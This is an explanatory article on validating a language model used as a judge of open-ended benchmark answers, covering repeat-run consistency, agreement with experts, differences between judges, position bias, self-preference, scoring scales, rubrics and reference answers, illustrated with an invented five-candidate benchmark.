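# Validating a language model as judge of open-ended answers: repeat runs, expert agreement, differences between judges and self-preference

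## What a model judge does and what has to be checked

A model judge is a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, prompted to score or compare answers written by other models or by people. Researchers use model judges mainly on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions for comparing models, when the questions have no single right answer. The models being compared are called candidates. A judge works much faster and more cheaply than human experts, and many published rankings now depend on judges' scores. But someone has to test a judge before its scores can support a claim that one model is better than another.

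### From an answer to a score

A short program can mark answers to some questions. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions. One gives the function f(x) = 4x³ − 9x − 14 and asks for f(2), and a program can check that the answer is 0. Another asks for an engaging travel blog post about a trip to Hawaii, which has no single correct answer to check for. Older automatic measures such as BLEU and ROUGE, which count the words and phrases an answer shares with a reference text, are little help here. Two excellent posts about Hawaii may share hardly any phrases, while adding "not" to a factual sentence reverses its meaning but keeps almost all its overlap with the reference.

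A model judge reads the answer instead. A program puts together a prompt containing the question, the candidate's answer, a rubric (the written criteria for scoring) and sometimes a reference answer. The judge replies with text, and the program picks the score out of it. The MT-Bench rubric is short. It lists helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, asks for a brief explanation, and then asks for a rating from 1 to 10 inside double square brackets so that the program can find it. (The judge can also see two answers and pick the better one, which is called pairwise comparison.)

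The rating is generated text, like the explanation before it, and nothing in the procedure ties an 8 to a fixed level of quality.

Zheng and colleagues named the method "LLM-as-a-judge" and gave it its first systematic test, though other groups were also trying the idea in early 2023. They had 58 people, mostly graduate students, compare answers from six models, and then had GPT-4 compare the same answers. Leaving ties out, GPT-4 agreed with the human verdicts 85% of the time, and the humans agreed with each other 81% of the time. With ties counted, the figures for first-turn answers fell to 66% and 63%. The 85% is an average, and agreement ranged from about 70% for models of similar strength to nearly 100% for models far apart in strength. Most rankings disputed today involve models of similar strength, so the lower end of that range is more relevant.

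In the same year, *G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) used a model judge to score news summaries. The prompt gives the task and the criteria, and the model writes its own list of evaluation steps, then fills in a form with a score. Because models tend to give whole numbers, which produces many ties, the final score is an average of the possible scores weighted by the probability the model assigns to each. With GPT-4 as judge, these scores had a rank correlation of 0.514 with human ratings, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. This was much higher than the correlations for three versions of ROUGE, which counts shared words, at between 0.165 and 0.205. But UniEval, an evaluator trained for the purpose, had already reached 0.474, and a correlation of 0.514 still leaves a lot of disagreement with people.

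### A scale that reads 2 kg too much

Suppose a bathroom scale always reads 2 kg too high. Somebody who weighs 70 kg steps on it five times and gets 72 every time. This scale has a bias, which is an error in the same direction at each reading. It has no noise, which is error that varies between readings even though the person's weight hasn't changed. A second scale gives 68, 71, 72, 69 and 70 for the same person. It is noisy, but its readings average exactly 70. Averaging more readings reduces the error from noise but not from bias. Repeating a biased measurement can even mislead, because five identical readings look like confirmation that the weight is correct.

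Reliability is how consistently a measurement repeats, whether or not it is right. Validity is how well it measures what it is meant to measure. The first scale is perfectly reliable but gives the wrong weight. A measurement can also be invalid without having a constant error. For example, a judge that in effect scored answers by their length could give the same scores on every run, with a sensible average, and still be measuring length instead of quality.

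Some biases do not affect a ranking. If a judge takes a point off every candidate's score, the order stays the same. Bias can distort the ranking when the size of the error differs between candidates.

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) found that judges can give consistent verdicts and still be biased. The study collected about 541,000 pairwise verdicts from 21 judges. Qwen 3 8B, a small model from Alibaba, gave almost the same verdicts when it was given the same comparisons again. Its test–retest reliability was 0.992, the highest of the 16 judges that took that test. It was also the judge most swayed by the order of the two answers. A judge that is given every pair in both orders should pick the first-placed answer half the time, but Qwen 3 8B's rate was 19 percentage points away from that. Repeat runs would not have revealed this bias, because the judge made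 the same mistake each time.

*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) argues, with a formal proof, that neither a judge's reliability nor its validity limits the other. The average of many scores from a very noisy judge can track quality well, as the second scale shows, even though a single such score seems unable to. Poor repeatability in single scores therefore doesn't settle whether the judge can track quality.

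### Answers that vary and scores that vary

An invented benchmark makes the rest easier to follow. It has 200 questions. Five candidates, A to E, answer each question once, which gives 1,000 answers. A frontier model, meaning one of the strongest available, scores every answer from 0 to 10. It is the same model as candidate A. Human experts also score 40 of the answers. The judge's averages come out like this:

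| Candidate | Judge's average score |
|---|---|
| A (same model as the judge) | 7.9 |
| B | 7.7 |
| C | 7.4 |
| D | 6.8 |
| E | 6.1 |

Now suppose the benchmark's makers run everything again a week later and B gets 7.6. B may have written different answers, some of them worse, because language models usually choose each next word partly at random. Or the judge might have scored even the old answers differently the second time. Users of B would also encounter the variation in its answers, but variation in the judge's scoring is measurement error.

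*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) splits the variance of a model's scores (their average squared distance from the mean) into two parts that add up to the total. Data variance comes from the choice of questions, since some are harder for the model than others. Prediction variance comes from the model answering the same question differently when asked again. A model judge adds a further part, its own randomness, which is easy to miss because generating new answers and scoring each one once combines the judge's randomness with the answering model's in a single number.

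Scoring the same answer repeatedly separates the judge's noise from the variation between answers. Suppose candidate B answers one question twenty times, the judge scores each answer once, and the scores have a variance of 0.64. The judge then scores one of those answers twenty times, and the variance is 0.36. If the judge is about equally noisy on all twenty answers, variation between the answers accounts for the remaining 0.28. Scoring the same answers again can average away the judge's noise, but reducing the effect of the variation between answers requires new answers.

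The variance of 0.36 is realistic. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models score the same answers 50 times each, and the scores for a given answer had a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of about 0.60 points on a 10-point scale. With this much noise, scores of 8 and 9 for two answers are weak evidence about which is better. Averaging over 200 questions reduces the noise in a candidate's mean score to 0.60/√200, or about 0.04 points, and the noise in the gap between two candidates to about 0.06. Judging noise of this size would rarely overturn A's lead of 0.2 over B.

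A small bias would reverse the ranking. If the judge scores its own answers 0.3 points too high, A's true average is 7.6 and B should be first. Running the judge a hundred times on every answer would make the averages more precise but would not remove the bias.

Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, put this into a formula and measured its parts. When a candidate answers each of n questions once and one judge, drawn at random from a panel, scores the answers, the variance of the candidate's average score is

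(Q + G + R)/n + J

Q is the variance between questions, and G is the variance between different answers to the same question. J is the variance of the judges' offsets, meaning how far each judge scores above or below the panel's average for that candidate. R is the remaining variance. Adding questions shrinks every term inside the brackets but does not change J.

Zhu and colleagues estimated these quantities on MT-Bench with five models that served both as candidates and as judges. For Llama 3.3 70B as the candidate, Q was 0.88, G 0.24, R 1.13 and J 0.50. The random part is therefore (0.88 + 0.24 + 1.13)/80, or 0.028, with the 80 questions of MT-Bench, and would be 0.011 with 200 questions. In points on the scale, the uncertainty with 200 questions would be about 0.1 from everything random and about 0.7 from the choice of judge. The choice of judge was also the larger source of uncertainty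 for the other four candidates.

G fell to zero for Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the randomness of strong candidates' answers may matter less than one would expect, at least on questions like these. R is harder to interpret because each judge scored each answer only once, so it mixes the judge's run-to-run noise with the reactions of particular judges to particular questions. J measures distance from the panel's average, so it does not capture errors that all five judges share, which is one reason to pay experts.

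A smaller case shows why it helps to test the candidate's randomness and the choice of judge separately. *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (2026) reports both tests on a new benchmark. Regenerating the answers to a tenth of the questions with five random seeds hardly changed the average scores, which alone would have suggested that the results were stable. But adding a second judge reversed the order of one pair of models, while leaving the gap between another pair nearly the same.

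### Four checks before the ranking goes out

The judge in the invented benchmark has to pass four checks.

A model judge has to give consistent results when it scores the same answers again. Otherwise, the order of close candidates in the published ranking is partly luck, and another run could change it. Judges differ a lot in this respect. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran four judges ten times each with the randomness setting at zero. Gemini 2.5 Pro named the same top models in every run, while two Claude Sonnet judges changed their top three or top five in roughly half of the comparisons between runs. Yet according to *Rating Roulette* (2025), studies that compare model judges with people often omit any measure of how consistent either is with itself.

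The judge has to agree with the experts on the 40 answers they scored. If it doesn't, the ranking may look precise, but it orders the models by something other than the quality the experts recognise. However, a judge can match many labels without measuring the quality it is meant to score. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* describes a family of scorers built to be blind to that quality, which still reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels in five public datasets. A judge's agreement figure therefore needs to be compared with what such a scorer would get.

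Other judges have to give similar results. Otherwise, the model ranked first depends on the choice of judge. In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, the five judges put three different models in first place on MT-Bench.

Finally, the judge must not favour its own answers, a fault known as self-preference. Otherwise a model may lead the published ranking only because it was also the judge. In Zhu and colleagues' data, Qwen 2.5 7B shared first place under its own judging but came last in the panel's average. However, it scored all five candidates within 0.15 points of each other, so the tie could also arise because its scores barely separate good answers from bad ones.

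## Choosing the scoring format, rubric and reference answer

The benchmark's makers have to decide whether the judge will score answers one at a time or compare them in pairs. They also have to choose a scale, write a rubric and a prompt, and decide whether to supply reference answers. Each choice can change how consistent the scores are and how well they match the experts' scores.

### Scoring one answer or comparing two

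Different judges agree with each other far more closely when they compare answers in pairs (pairwise comparison) than when they score answers one at a time (pointwise scoring).

*Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) tested both pairwise comparison and scoring on systems, meaning models with particular prompts. Four judges compared answers from 12 systems with GPT-4o mini's answers to the same 24 questions. The variance from judges disagreeing about which systems were better was about 1% of the variance between systems. When nine judges instead scored answers to MT-Bench questions from 0 to 5, this disagreement was about two thirds of the variance between systems, and still about a quarter with only the six current-generation judges.

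The 12 systems ranged from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.4 mini, and judges should agree more easily about models so far apart. But dropping the 2023 models raised the pairwise figure only to between 3% and 5%. A likely explanation is that in a pairwise comparison the judge can measure one answer against the other, whereas nothing defines what a 7 means when it scores one answer alone.

Comparisons, however, hide the size of a difference, since a narrow win counts as much as a large one. Yagubyan deliberately used pairs of good answers, whose average scores typically differed by only 0.19 points out of 10 for one judge and 0.36 for the other. Both judges still picked winners, and on many questions the winner changed from run to run.

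Win rates can also miss small differences between systems. Anand calculated that, with one judge and 30 questions, two systems' win rates had to differ by 19.1 percentage points before the difference could be distinguished from noise. With 500 questions, the threshold was still 10.1 points. The median improvement in 53 published comparisons was 7.0 points.

Pairwise comparison also requires more judgments than pointwise scoring. Comparing all five candidates in the invented benchmark with each other means judging ten pairs per question, or 2,000 judgments over 200 questions, while pointwise scoring needs 1,000.

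### The order of the two answers

Position bias, which was so strong in Qwen 3 8B, is the tendency to favour an answer because of its place in the order. In Anand's test, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first than when it came second. With a bias of this size, a system that deserves to win 60% of its comparisons would win about 64% if its answers always came first and about 56% if they always came second. Subtracting a fixed correction would not remove the bias, because the advantage varied between systems and was as large as 25 points.

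Position bias doesn't always favour the first answer. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) had four judges compare summaries of 200 science articles from The Guardian, all kept to about a tenth of the article's length. The judges saw each pair in both orders and had to pick a winner. Depending on the judge and the layout of the prompt, swapping the order changed the winner in 24% to 53% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from choosing at random. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured the summary next to the article, which was the first summary if the article came before the pair and the second if it came after.

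A judge with little position bias on one task can have a lot on another. On MT-Bench, Norman and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 picked the first answer almost exactly half the time, while GPT-5.4 was 8.3 percentage points away from half. Yet Opus 4.6 showed one of the most visible position effects in *Tampered ML* (2026), where models had to tell a sound research design from one with a planted flaw. Claude Haiku 4.5 was only 4.1 points away from half on MT-Bench. But when *BayesJudge* (2026) had Haiku compare pairs of summaries in both orders, Haiku chose whichever summary came second both times for 794 pairs, and whichever came first both times for only one. Benchmark makers therefore need to check for position bias on their own questions.

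To cancel out any constant advantage for one position, the judge compares every pair twice, with the answers swapped the second time. If it picks candidate B's answer in both orders, B wins. If it picks B's answer in one order and C's in the other, the result is a tie.

Counting these reversals as ties loses little information. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) tested four judges on JudgeBench, a set of pairs with known correct verdicts. Verdicts that stayed the same when the answers were swapped were right 60% to 69% of the time. When the verdict changed, the one from the original order was right only 47% to 51% of the time, about as often as guessing. Showing each pair once in a random order takes half as many judgments and evens out the advantage of position over many questions, but it leaves these near-guesses in the results and doesn't show how many there are.

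Another option is to let the judge call a tie. Zarei and colleagues combined this with a prompt that made the judge consider each criterion separately before its verdict. The two changes together reduced disagreement between verdicts on the same answers shown in opposite orders by 44% to 65%. The judges became more consistent, but the study had no human verdicts to compare with, so they may not have become more accurate.

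Only 15.9% of the papers with judged comparisons in Anand's audit controlled the order of the answers, although some of the others used pointwise scores, where order doesn't matter. For the invented benchmark, judging each pair in both orders would bring the number of judgments to 4,000.

### The scale and the template

Anand also had judges score answers to the same MT-Bench questions with two formats. One was a generic rubric with a scale from 0 to 5, and the other was MT-Bench's own prompt template, with its scale from 1 to 10 and its reference answers for mathematics, reasoning and coding. The judges distinguished the systems better with MT-Bench's format. Across the same 38 systems, 33 questions and 8 judges, differences between systems accounted for 8.4% of the variance in scores, compared with 4.8% under the generic rubric. Most of the variance under both formats came from other sources,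 such as the questions and the judges.

The template, scale and references all changed together, so the test can't show which of them helped. Most of the gain came from the systems' average scores moving further apart. The scores became only slightly less noisy. With 30 questions, the smallest gap between two systems that one judge could reliably detect fell from 0.61 to 0.56 points on a common scale of 0 to 5.

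In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 mini score the same answers on 13 scales, changing nothing else, and converted every score to a range of 0 to 100. Of these scores, 14.2% differed by more than 10 points from the same answer's score on the 0-to-5 scale. Rounding can't explain differences this large, because steps on the 0-to-5 scale are 20 points apart and rounding to the nearest one changes a score by at most 10. Some of the differences may be run-to-run noise. Differences of more than 10 points were more common on tasks that called for more judgment, such as writing (19.9% of scores), than on tasks with checkable answers (11.8%).

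The worst scales had an unusual maximum. On a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, the judge gave 7.0 in 58.5% of cases, apparently treating it as full marks, although it converts to only 80 out of 100. Telling the judge that an excellent answer should get the maximum cut the share of scores that moved by more than 10 points from 64.8% to 3.2% on a set of mathematics problems. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of open-ended requests, the share fell only from 97.1% to 71.6%.

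Few benchmarks use a scale like that, but ordinary scales can also cause problems. On the scale from 0 to 5, GPT-5 mini gave full marks in 78.9% of cases, which makes it hard to separate good answers from excellent ones. Its average on Arena-Hard was 97.4 out of 100 with that scale and 93.3 with a scale from 0 to 10. The wider scale left a little more room at the top, but without expert scores we can't tell whether the lower average was more accurate.

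### A correct reference answer

A reference answer helps most on questions that the judge would get wrong. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) collected 1,200 answers from six models to 160 business and finance questions and 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, and obtained three expert verdicts on whether each answer was correct. Five of the models then judged the answers with no reference, with the judge's own answer as the reference, or with a reference written by a person.

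The table gives Cohen's kappa for agreement between GPT-4o and experts when GPT-4o judged answers one at a time. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

| Reference | Questions GPT-4o had answered correctly | Questions GPT-4o had answered incorrectly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| Written by GPT-4o | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| Written by a person | 0.59 | 0.81 |

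One of the finance questions, for example, asks how a two-year telephone lease affects a company's accounts for 2023. The company pays $3,000 when the lease starts in April 2023 and $9,000 at the end of each year of the lease. The total cost is $21,000, or $10,500 a year, so the expense for the nine months in 2023 is $7,875. A judge that mistook the $3,000 already paid for the expense would pass every answer with the same mistake and fail the correct ones. With a reference answer in the prompt, the judge can check each answer against $7,875.

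The reference answer has to be correct, but a model can write it. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, the judges' agreement with experts was 0.69 with references written by people and 0.61 with GPT-4o's own answers after people had verified them. Agreement was 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with references that contained a deliberate error, so using an incorrect reference can be worse than using none.

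Unchecked references often contain errors. Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of the 40 references GPT-4 wrote for MT-Bench's mathematics and reasoning questions were wrong or had faulty reasoning. Anand's judges also used MT-Bench's references, so part of the improvement from 4.8% to 8.4% could come from judges relying on the same mistakes.

A current frontier judge would get fewer of these questions wrong than GPT-4o, which is now an old model. But a benchmark hard enough to separate the best models is likely to include some questions its judge can't answer.

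### How much rubric

*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) tested newer models on 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams. Its rubrics include the criteria for awarding marks and, where there is one, the official answer. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 answered the questions at three levels of reasoning effort each. Each of these six setups then judged all six answer sheets and two control sheets, one blank and one with the official answers, three times, producing 3,456 verdicts.

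For the 12 questions with the most detailed criteria, Lin then removed parts of the rubric and had the same judges score the answers again. Lin measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, here the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences between answers rather than from the judges. It was 0.880 with the full rubric and 0.888 with the official answer alone, so removing the criteria made no measurable difference to agreement. With neither the criteria nor the official answer, it fell to 0.628, and scores rose by an average of 7.4% of full marks. The mathematics question was unaffected, presumably because the judges could work out the answer themselves. This fits the pattern in *No Free Labels*.

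Lin's experiment had no human markers, so it measured whether the judges agreed with each other, not whether they were right. The results are also discouraging for questions without a correct answer, because the six writers' essay scores differed by at most 4% of full marks, even with a rubric that defined 26 levels. The essays may have been equally good, or the judges may have been unable to tell them apart.

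*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, compares five ways of using a rubric, including breaking it into smaller parts. The study used five models as judges and four sets of material that experts had already scored: student essays, responses to harmful requests, answers to biology questions, and records of AI agents trying to order DNA. The table gives the average error with GPT-4.1 as the judge, as a fraction of the scale, so an error of 0.12 would be 1.2 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Dashes mark untested combinations.

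| Method | Essays | Harmful requests | Biology | DNA orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single rubric: the whole rubric in one prompt | 0.134 | 0.098 | 0.120 | 0.038 |
| Metaprompting: a model first rewrites the rubric in more detail | 0.131 | 0.436 | 0.129 | 0.133 |
| List of items: the judge checks each required point separately | – | – | 0.144 | 0.086 |
| Criteria decomposition: a model splits the rubric into weighted parts | 0.136 | 0.235 | – | – |
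| Prompt optimisation: software searches for the best prompt using synthetic examples | 0.202 | 0.469 | 0.122 | 0.188 |

The single rubric was the best method or very close to it on all four sets, though some of the differences on the essays and the biology questions are too small to mean much. Metaprompting did especially badly on the harmful requests, where four of the five judges had an error of 0.436 or 0.437. Such similar figures suggest that the rewritten rubric made the judges give nearly every response the same score.

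RAND's main result is that the judge using the single rubric had 9 to 25 percentage points less error than weaker judges using the same kind of rubric. Because the models differed and the kind of rubric didn't, this is better evidence about the choice of model than about the choice of method.

Some smaller models did better with a list of items. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, checking each point separately cut the error on the biology questions from 0.263 to 0.155. Four of the five judges came from OpenAI and none was a reasoning model, so the results may not apply to current frontier judges. But a checklist also did worse in Anand's trial with one judge. It separated systems about four times worse than a general rubric did, and Anand dropped it.

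### The wording of the prompt

Two prompts that ask for the same thing can produce different winners. Yagubyan wrote one that began "You are an impartial judge" and another that began "Please act as a fair and unbiased evaluator" and added step-by-step instructions. Two judges compared a pair of answers to each of ten questions, 20 times with each prompt. The majority verdict changed with the prompt in 5 of the 20 combinations of judge and question.

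Some of those changes may be due to chance. If a judge is evenly split on a pair, two batches of 20 runs with the same prompt will disagree about half the time. The added instructions also changed more than the wording. Krumdick and colleagues rephrased their own prompt for judging single answers as correct or incorrect and found no meaningful difference. Wording probably matters most when two answers are close in quality and there is no correct answer to check them against, which is common on open-ended benchmarks.

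### Choices for the invented benchmark

The makers of the invented benchmark choose pointwise scoring. It takes 1,000 judgments instead of 4,000, and the experts can score their 40 answers in the same way, so the two sets of scores are directly comparable. But judges disagree more about pointwise scores, and adding questions won't fix that, so the makers will need to try other judges. Comparing A and B directly wouldn't settle which of these two close leaders is better, because the judge is the same model as A and might favour its own answers in that format as well.

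Scores are whole numbers from 0 to 10. The judge's prompt contains a single short rubric, which the experts also use. An answer gets 10 if it is correct, complete and clear, with nothing an expert would change. It gets 5 if the main point is right but a substantial part is missing or wrong, and 0 if it is wrong throughout or doesn't address the question. Defining the top mark should make the judge less likely to treat a 9 as full marks.

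Every question with a correct answer gets a reference answer. A model that isn't one of the five candidates drafts it, and experts check and correct the draft. The makers don't let the judge write its own references, because Krumdick and colleagues found that judges that did so were especially lenient towards their own answers. For questions without a correct answer, the judge has only the rubric. The makers label these questions so that they can later check whether the scores on them separate the candidates at all.

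They try out different prompt wordings on a few spare answers, not on the 40 that the experts score. Choosing the wording that best matched the experts' scores on those 40 would make the judge look better than it is. They then save the exact text of the chosen prompt and use it for all 1,000 answers. If they change it later, they will have to score every answer again.

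## Scoring the same answer again to measure run-to-run variance

With the prompt fixed, the makers of the hypothetical benchmark can test whether the judge gives the same answer the same score twice. They need some saved answers and a few hundred extra requests to the judge, but no experts.

### Running the test

The makers take 100 answers, the five candidates' answers to 20 of the 200 questions. They include questions with and without reference answers, since the judge may be more consistent on one kind. The judge then scores every answer five times, each time in a separate request that doesn't include its earlier scores. The answers, the prompt, the judge's version and all its settings stay the same, so any difference between an answer's five scores comes from the judge. In a test of pairwise comparison, the order of the two answers would have to stay the same too.

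Adding answers improves the estimate of run-to-run noise at least as much as adding runs. If the judge scores m answers k times each, the relative uncertainty of the estimate is roughly 1/√(2m(k − 1)). This is about 4% for 100 answers with five runs each, and 50% for one answer with three runs. The real uncertainty is somewhat larger, because the formula treats the judge as about equally noisy on all answers.

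The makers also have to count replies that contain no score. In a pilot by Ayyagari, about 24% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's replies had no readable verdict because the judge kept writing until it reached the length limit. Requiring a fixed format with a verdict field almost eliminated the problem. Anand found that some reasoning models returned empty replies when the limit allowed only enough text for a score. Dropping such replies without counting them could make a judge look more consistent than it is, if it fails most often on answers that are hard to score.

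### Five ways to summarise the repeats

Suppose the judge gives these scores to four candidates' answers to the same question:

| Candidate | Scores in five runs | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9, 9, 9, 8, 10 | 9 | 0.5 |
| B | 8, 8, 8, 8, 8 | 8 | 0 |
| C | 7, 8, 7, 7, 6 | 7 | 0.5 |
| D | 5, 5, 6, 4, 5 | 5 | 0.5 |

The within-answer standard deviation shows how far a single score typically falls from the judge's own average for that answer. The variance of an answer's k scores is

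s² = Σ(x − mean)²/(k − 1)

The four variances average 0.375, and the square root of that is 0.61 points. Some studies divide by k instead of k − 1, which makes the standard deviation 18% smaller with three runs.

The exact-agreement rate is the share of answers that get the same score in every run. Here it is one in four. It is easy to understand, but it falls as the number of runs rises, and a change from 8 to 9 counts as much as a change from 8 to 2.

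The flip rate applies to verdicts, such as which of two answers is better. If the most common verdict comes up n times in k runs, then

flip rate = 1 − n/k

A scores higher than B in four of the five runs and ties with B in the other, so the flip rate by Yagubyan's definition is 1 − 4/5, or 20%. Ayyagari instead uses the share of all pairs of runs that disagree. The run with the tie disagrees with each of the other four, so four of the ten pairs disagree and the flip rate is 40%. Flip rates from different papers are comparable only if the papers use the same definition.

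A judge that gave every answer an 8 would look perfect on all three measures. The intraclass correlation (ICC), which Lin used for agreement between judges, avoids this problem by comparing the judge's noise with the differences between answers:

ICC = variance between answers/(variance between answers + variance within answers)

In the example, the variance of the four means is 2.92. Part of that is noise, because each mean comes from only five scores. Subtracting this noise, 0.375/5, leaves 2.84, so the ICC is 2.84/(2.84 + 0.375), or 0.88. About 88% of the variance in single scores comes from differences between the answers, and the rest is noise.

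The ICC therefore depends on the answers as well as on the judge. A judge with a within-answer standard deviation of 0.6 points has an ICC of 0.92 if the answers' average scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, but only 0.58 if the averages have a standard deviation of 0.7. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) criticises a published analysis for taking reliability below 0.7 as a sign that a model was unfit to judge, although the choice of answers had helped to produce the low figure. Reporting the within-answer standard deviation in points alongside the ICC makes this mistake less likely.

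Krippendorff's alpha compares the disagreement between runs with the disagreement expected by chance:

α = 1 − observed disagreement/expected disagreement

The observed disagreement is the average distance between two scores for the same answer. The expected disagreement is the average distance between any two scores in the whole set. As with Cohen's kappa, an alpha of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Researchers commonly treat 0.8 as the threshold for good agreement.

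The correction for chance matters most when one label is very common. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier give the example of a label that applies to 95% of items. Two raters who assigned labels at random in these proportions would agree 90.5% of the time, so 90% agreement would be slightly worse than chance.

Alpha depends on how you measure the distance between two scores. With squared differences, the example has an observed disagreement of 0.75 and an expected disagreement of 5.24, so alpha is 0.86. If any two different scores count as equally far apart, alpha is 0.37 for the same 20 scores. The simpler measure suits labels with no order, such as "consistent" and "inconsistent". For scores from 0 to 10, it makes the judge look much worse than it is, because most changes are by a single point.

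### Why temperature 0 does not guarantee identical scores

A language model chooses each token (a word or part of a word) partly at random, and the temperature setting controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0, the model always chooses the most likely token, so the same prompt should always produce the same reply.

Even when a judge model is set to always pick the most likely token, it often doesn't produce the same output each time it scores the same answer. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions can change the result. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. A provider's servers process many customers' requests together, and the mix of requests can affect the order of the additions. When two tokens are almost equally likely, these tiny differences can change which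 one the model picks. The judge's explanation then continues from a different word and may end in a different score.

Many large models also use only some of their parts for each token, and other customers' requests can affect which ones. Ayyagari suggests these mechanisms, along with differences between machines, as likely causes of the changing verdicts, but did not test them. If they are the causes, it makes sense to spread the repeat runs over different times of day, when the servers are handling different requests.

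Yagubyan found that moving from temperature 1 to 0 cut the average flip rate from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1 mini. Fixing the seed, the number that starts a random number generator, doesn't guarantee identical scores either. *MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, used GPT-4o mini as a judge with a fixed seed and temperature 0, and the judge's scores still varied.

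### Fifty runs with two small judges

Yagubyan's main experiment used two answers to each of 29 tasks in ten categories, including writing, coding and ethics. GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini compared each pair 50 times and scored each answer 50 times, at temperature 1.

The average flip rate was 13.6%, so about one verdict in seven differed from the judge's most common verdict on that question. The rate varied widely between questions. The median was 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, and about a third of the questions never produced a different verdict, but each judge had 8 questions with flip rates above 20%. GPT-4.1 mini's rate on one reasoning question was 56%. A rate above 50% is possible because a judge can also declare a tie, which makes three possible verdicts.

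The ICC of the single scores was 0.58 for GPT-4o mini and 0.77 for GPT-4.1 mini, so noise made up 42% and 23% of the variance in their scores. The answers were nearly all good, and the average scores were 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. Similar answers lower the ICC, so both judges would probably have had higher ICCs on a mix of good and bad answers.

Yagubyan also calculated how many votes a stable majority needs, by drawing random samples from the 50 runs and comparing each sample's majority with the majority of all 50. A single verdict matched 86.6% of the time. Three votes raised this to about 90%, and 11 votes to 95%. For the 15 questions whose verdicts varied most, it took 15 votes to reach 90%. The judge may have no preference on these questions, in which case a tie is a more accurate result than a narrow majority.

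These figures probably overstate the noise on an ordinary benchmark. Both judges are small, older models, and the answers in each pair were close in quality. The order of the two answers also varied at random between trials, so a judge that always preferred the first answer would have appeared inconsistent. GPT-4o mini favoured the first answer on 21 of the 29 questions. The flip rate therefore mixes run-to-run noise with position bias, and position bias may explain some of the changes at temperature 0. It doesn't affect the ICC or the standard deviation, because they come from answers scored one at a time.

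Yagubyan estimates that a benchmark of 100 questions would have 13.6 incorrect outcomes per run. But when a verdict differs from the judge's majority verdict, the majority may be the wrong one. Changes in a candidate's favour would also partly cancel changes against it in the final ranking.

### Voting compared with turning sampling off

Haldar and Hockenmaier ran three openly available models three times each on several tasks. On SummaC, where the judge decides whether a summary is factually consistent with an article, alpha was 0.33 for Llama 3.1 70B, 0.63 for a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 and 0.79 for Qwen 3 32B. On pairs of MT-Bench conversations, the figures were 0.27, 0.51 and 0.56. Even Qwen 3 gave the same verdict in all three runs for only 61.3% of these pairs. A judge's consistency on one task therefore doesn't reliably predict its consistency on another.

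The study then compared the SummaC verdicts with human labels. The table gives balanced accuracy in percent, which is the average of the judge's accuracy on consistent summaries and on inconsistent ones. For the last column, the judge always picked the most likely token, as at temperature 0.

| Judge | Single run, on average | Majority of three runs | Sampling turned off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 59.1 | 61.4 | 58.4 |
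| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 69.8 | 72.3 | 69.3 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 79.4 | 80.6 | 79.2 |

The majority vote beat decoding without sampling by 1.4 to 3.0 percentage points. A likely reason is that sampling varies the judge's reasoning between runs, so the majority can outvote an occasional mistake. Without sampling, the judge follows the same reasoning each time and repeats any mistake in it.

Haldar and Hockenmaier conclude that turning sampling off makes performance worse, but the loss compared with a single sampled run was at most 0.7 points and never exceeded the standard deviation between the same judge's runs. Temperature 0 looks like a reasonable choice when each answer can be scored only once, because it removes much of the noise with little or no loss of accuracy. Sampling several scores and averaging them is probably better when the budget allows it.

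### Newer judges

Ayyagari's four judges are newer than Yagubyan's, and they always saw the two answers in the same order. At temperature 0, pairs of runs disagreed from 0.13% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 on Arena-Hard to 9.7% of the time for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on AlpacaEval 2, another set of open-ended requests. Gemini 2.5 Pro's runs disagreed about 5% of the time on both sets.

Gemini gave the same verdict in all ten runs on 87.5% of Arena-Hard comparisons. In the other 12.5%, about 40% of pairs of runs disagreed. Only a quarter of these comparisons had a single run that differed from the other nine, so the judge was often close to evenly split.

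Scores on a scale were also more stable. When Gemini 2.5 Pro scored first-turn MT-Bench answers from 1 to 10, its scores for the same answer had a standard deviation of about 0.11, compared with 0.60 for Yagubyan's judges at temperature 1. However, its average score was 9.58, which left little room for variation. Its standard deviation rose to 0.21 on second-turn answers, which it had to score without seeing the first turn, so missing context seems to make a judge less consistent.

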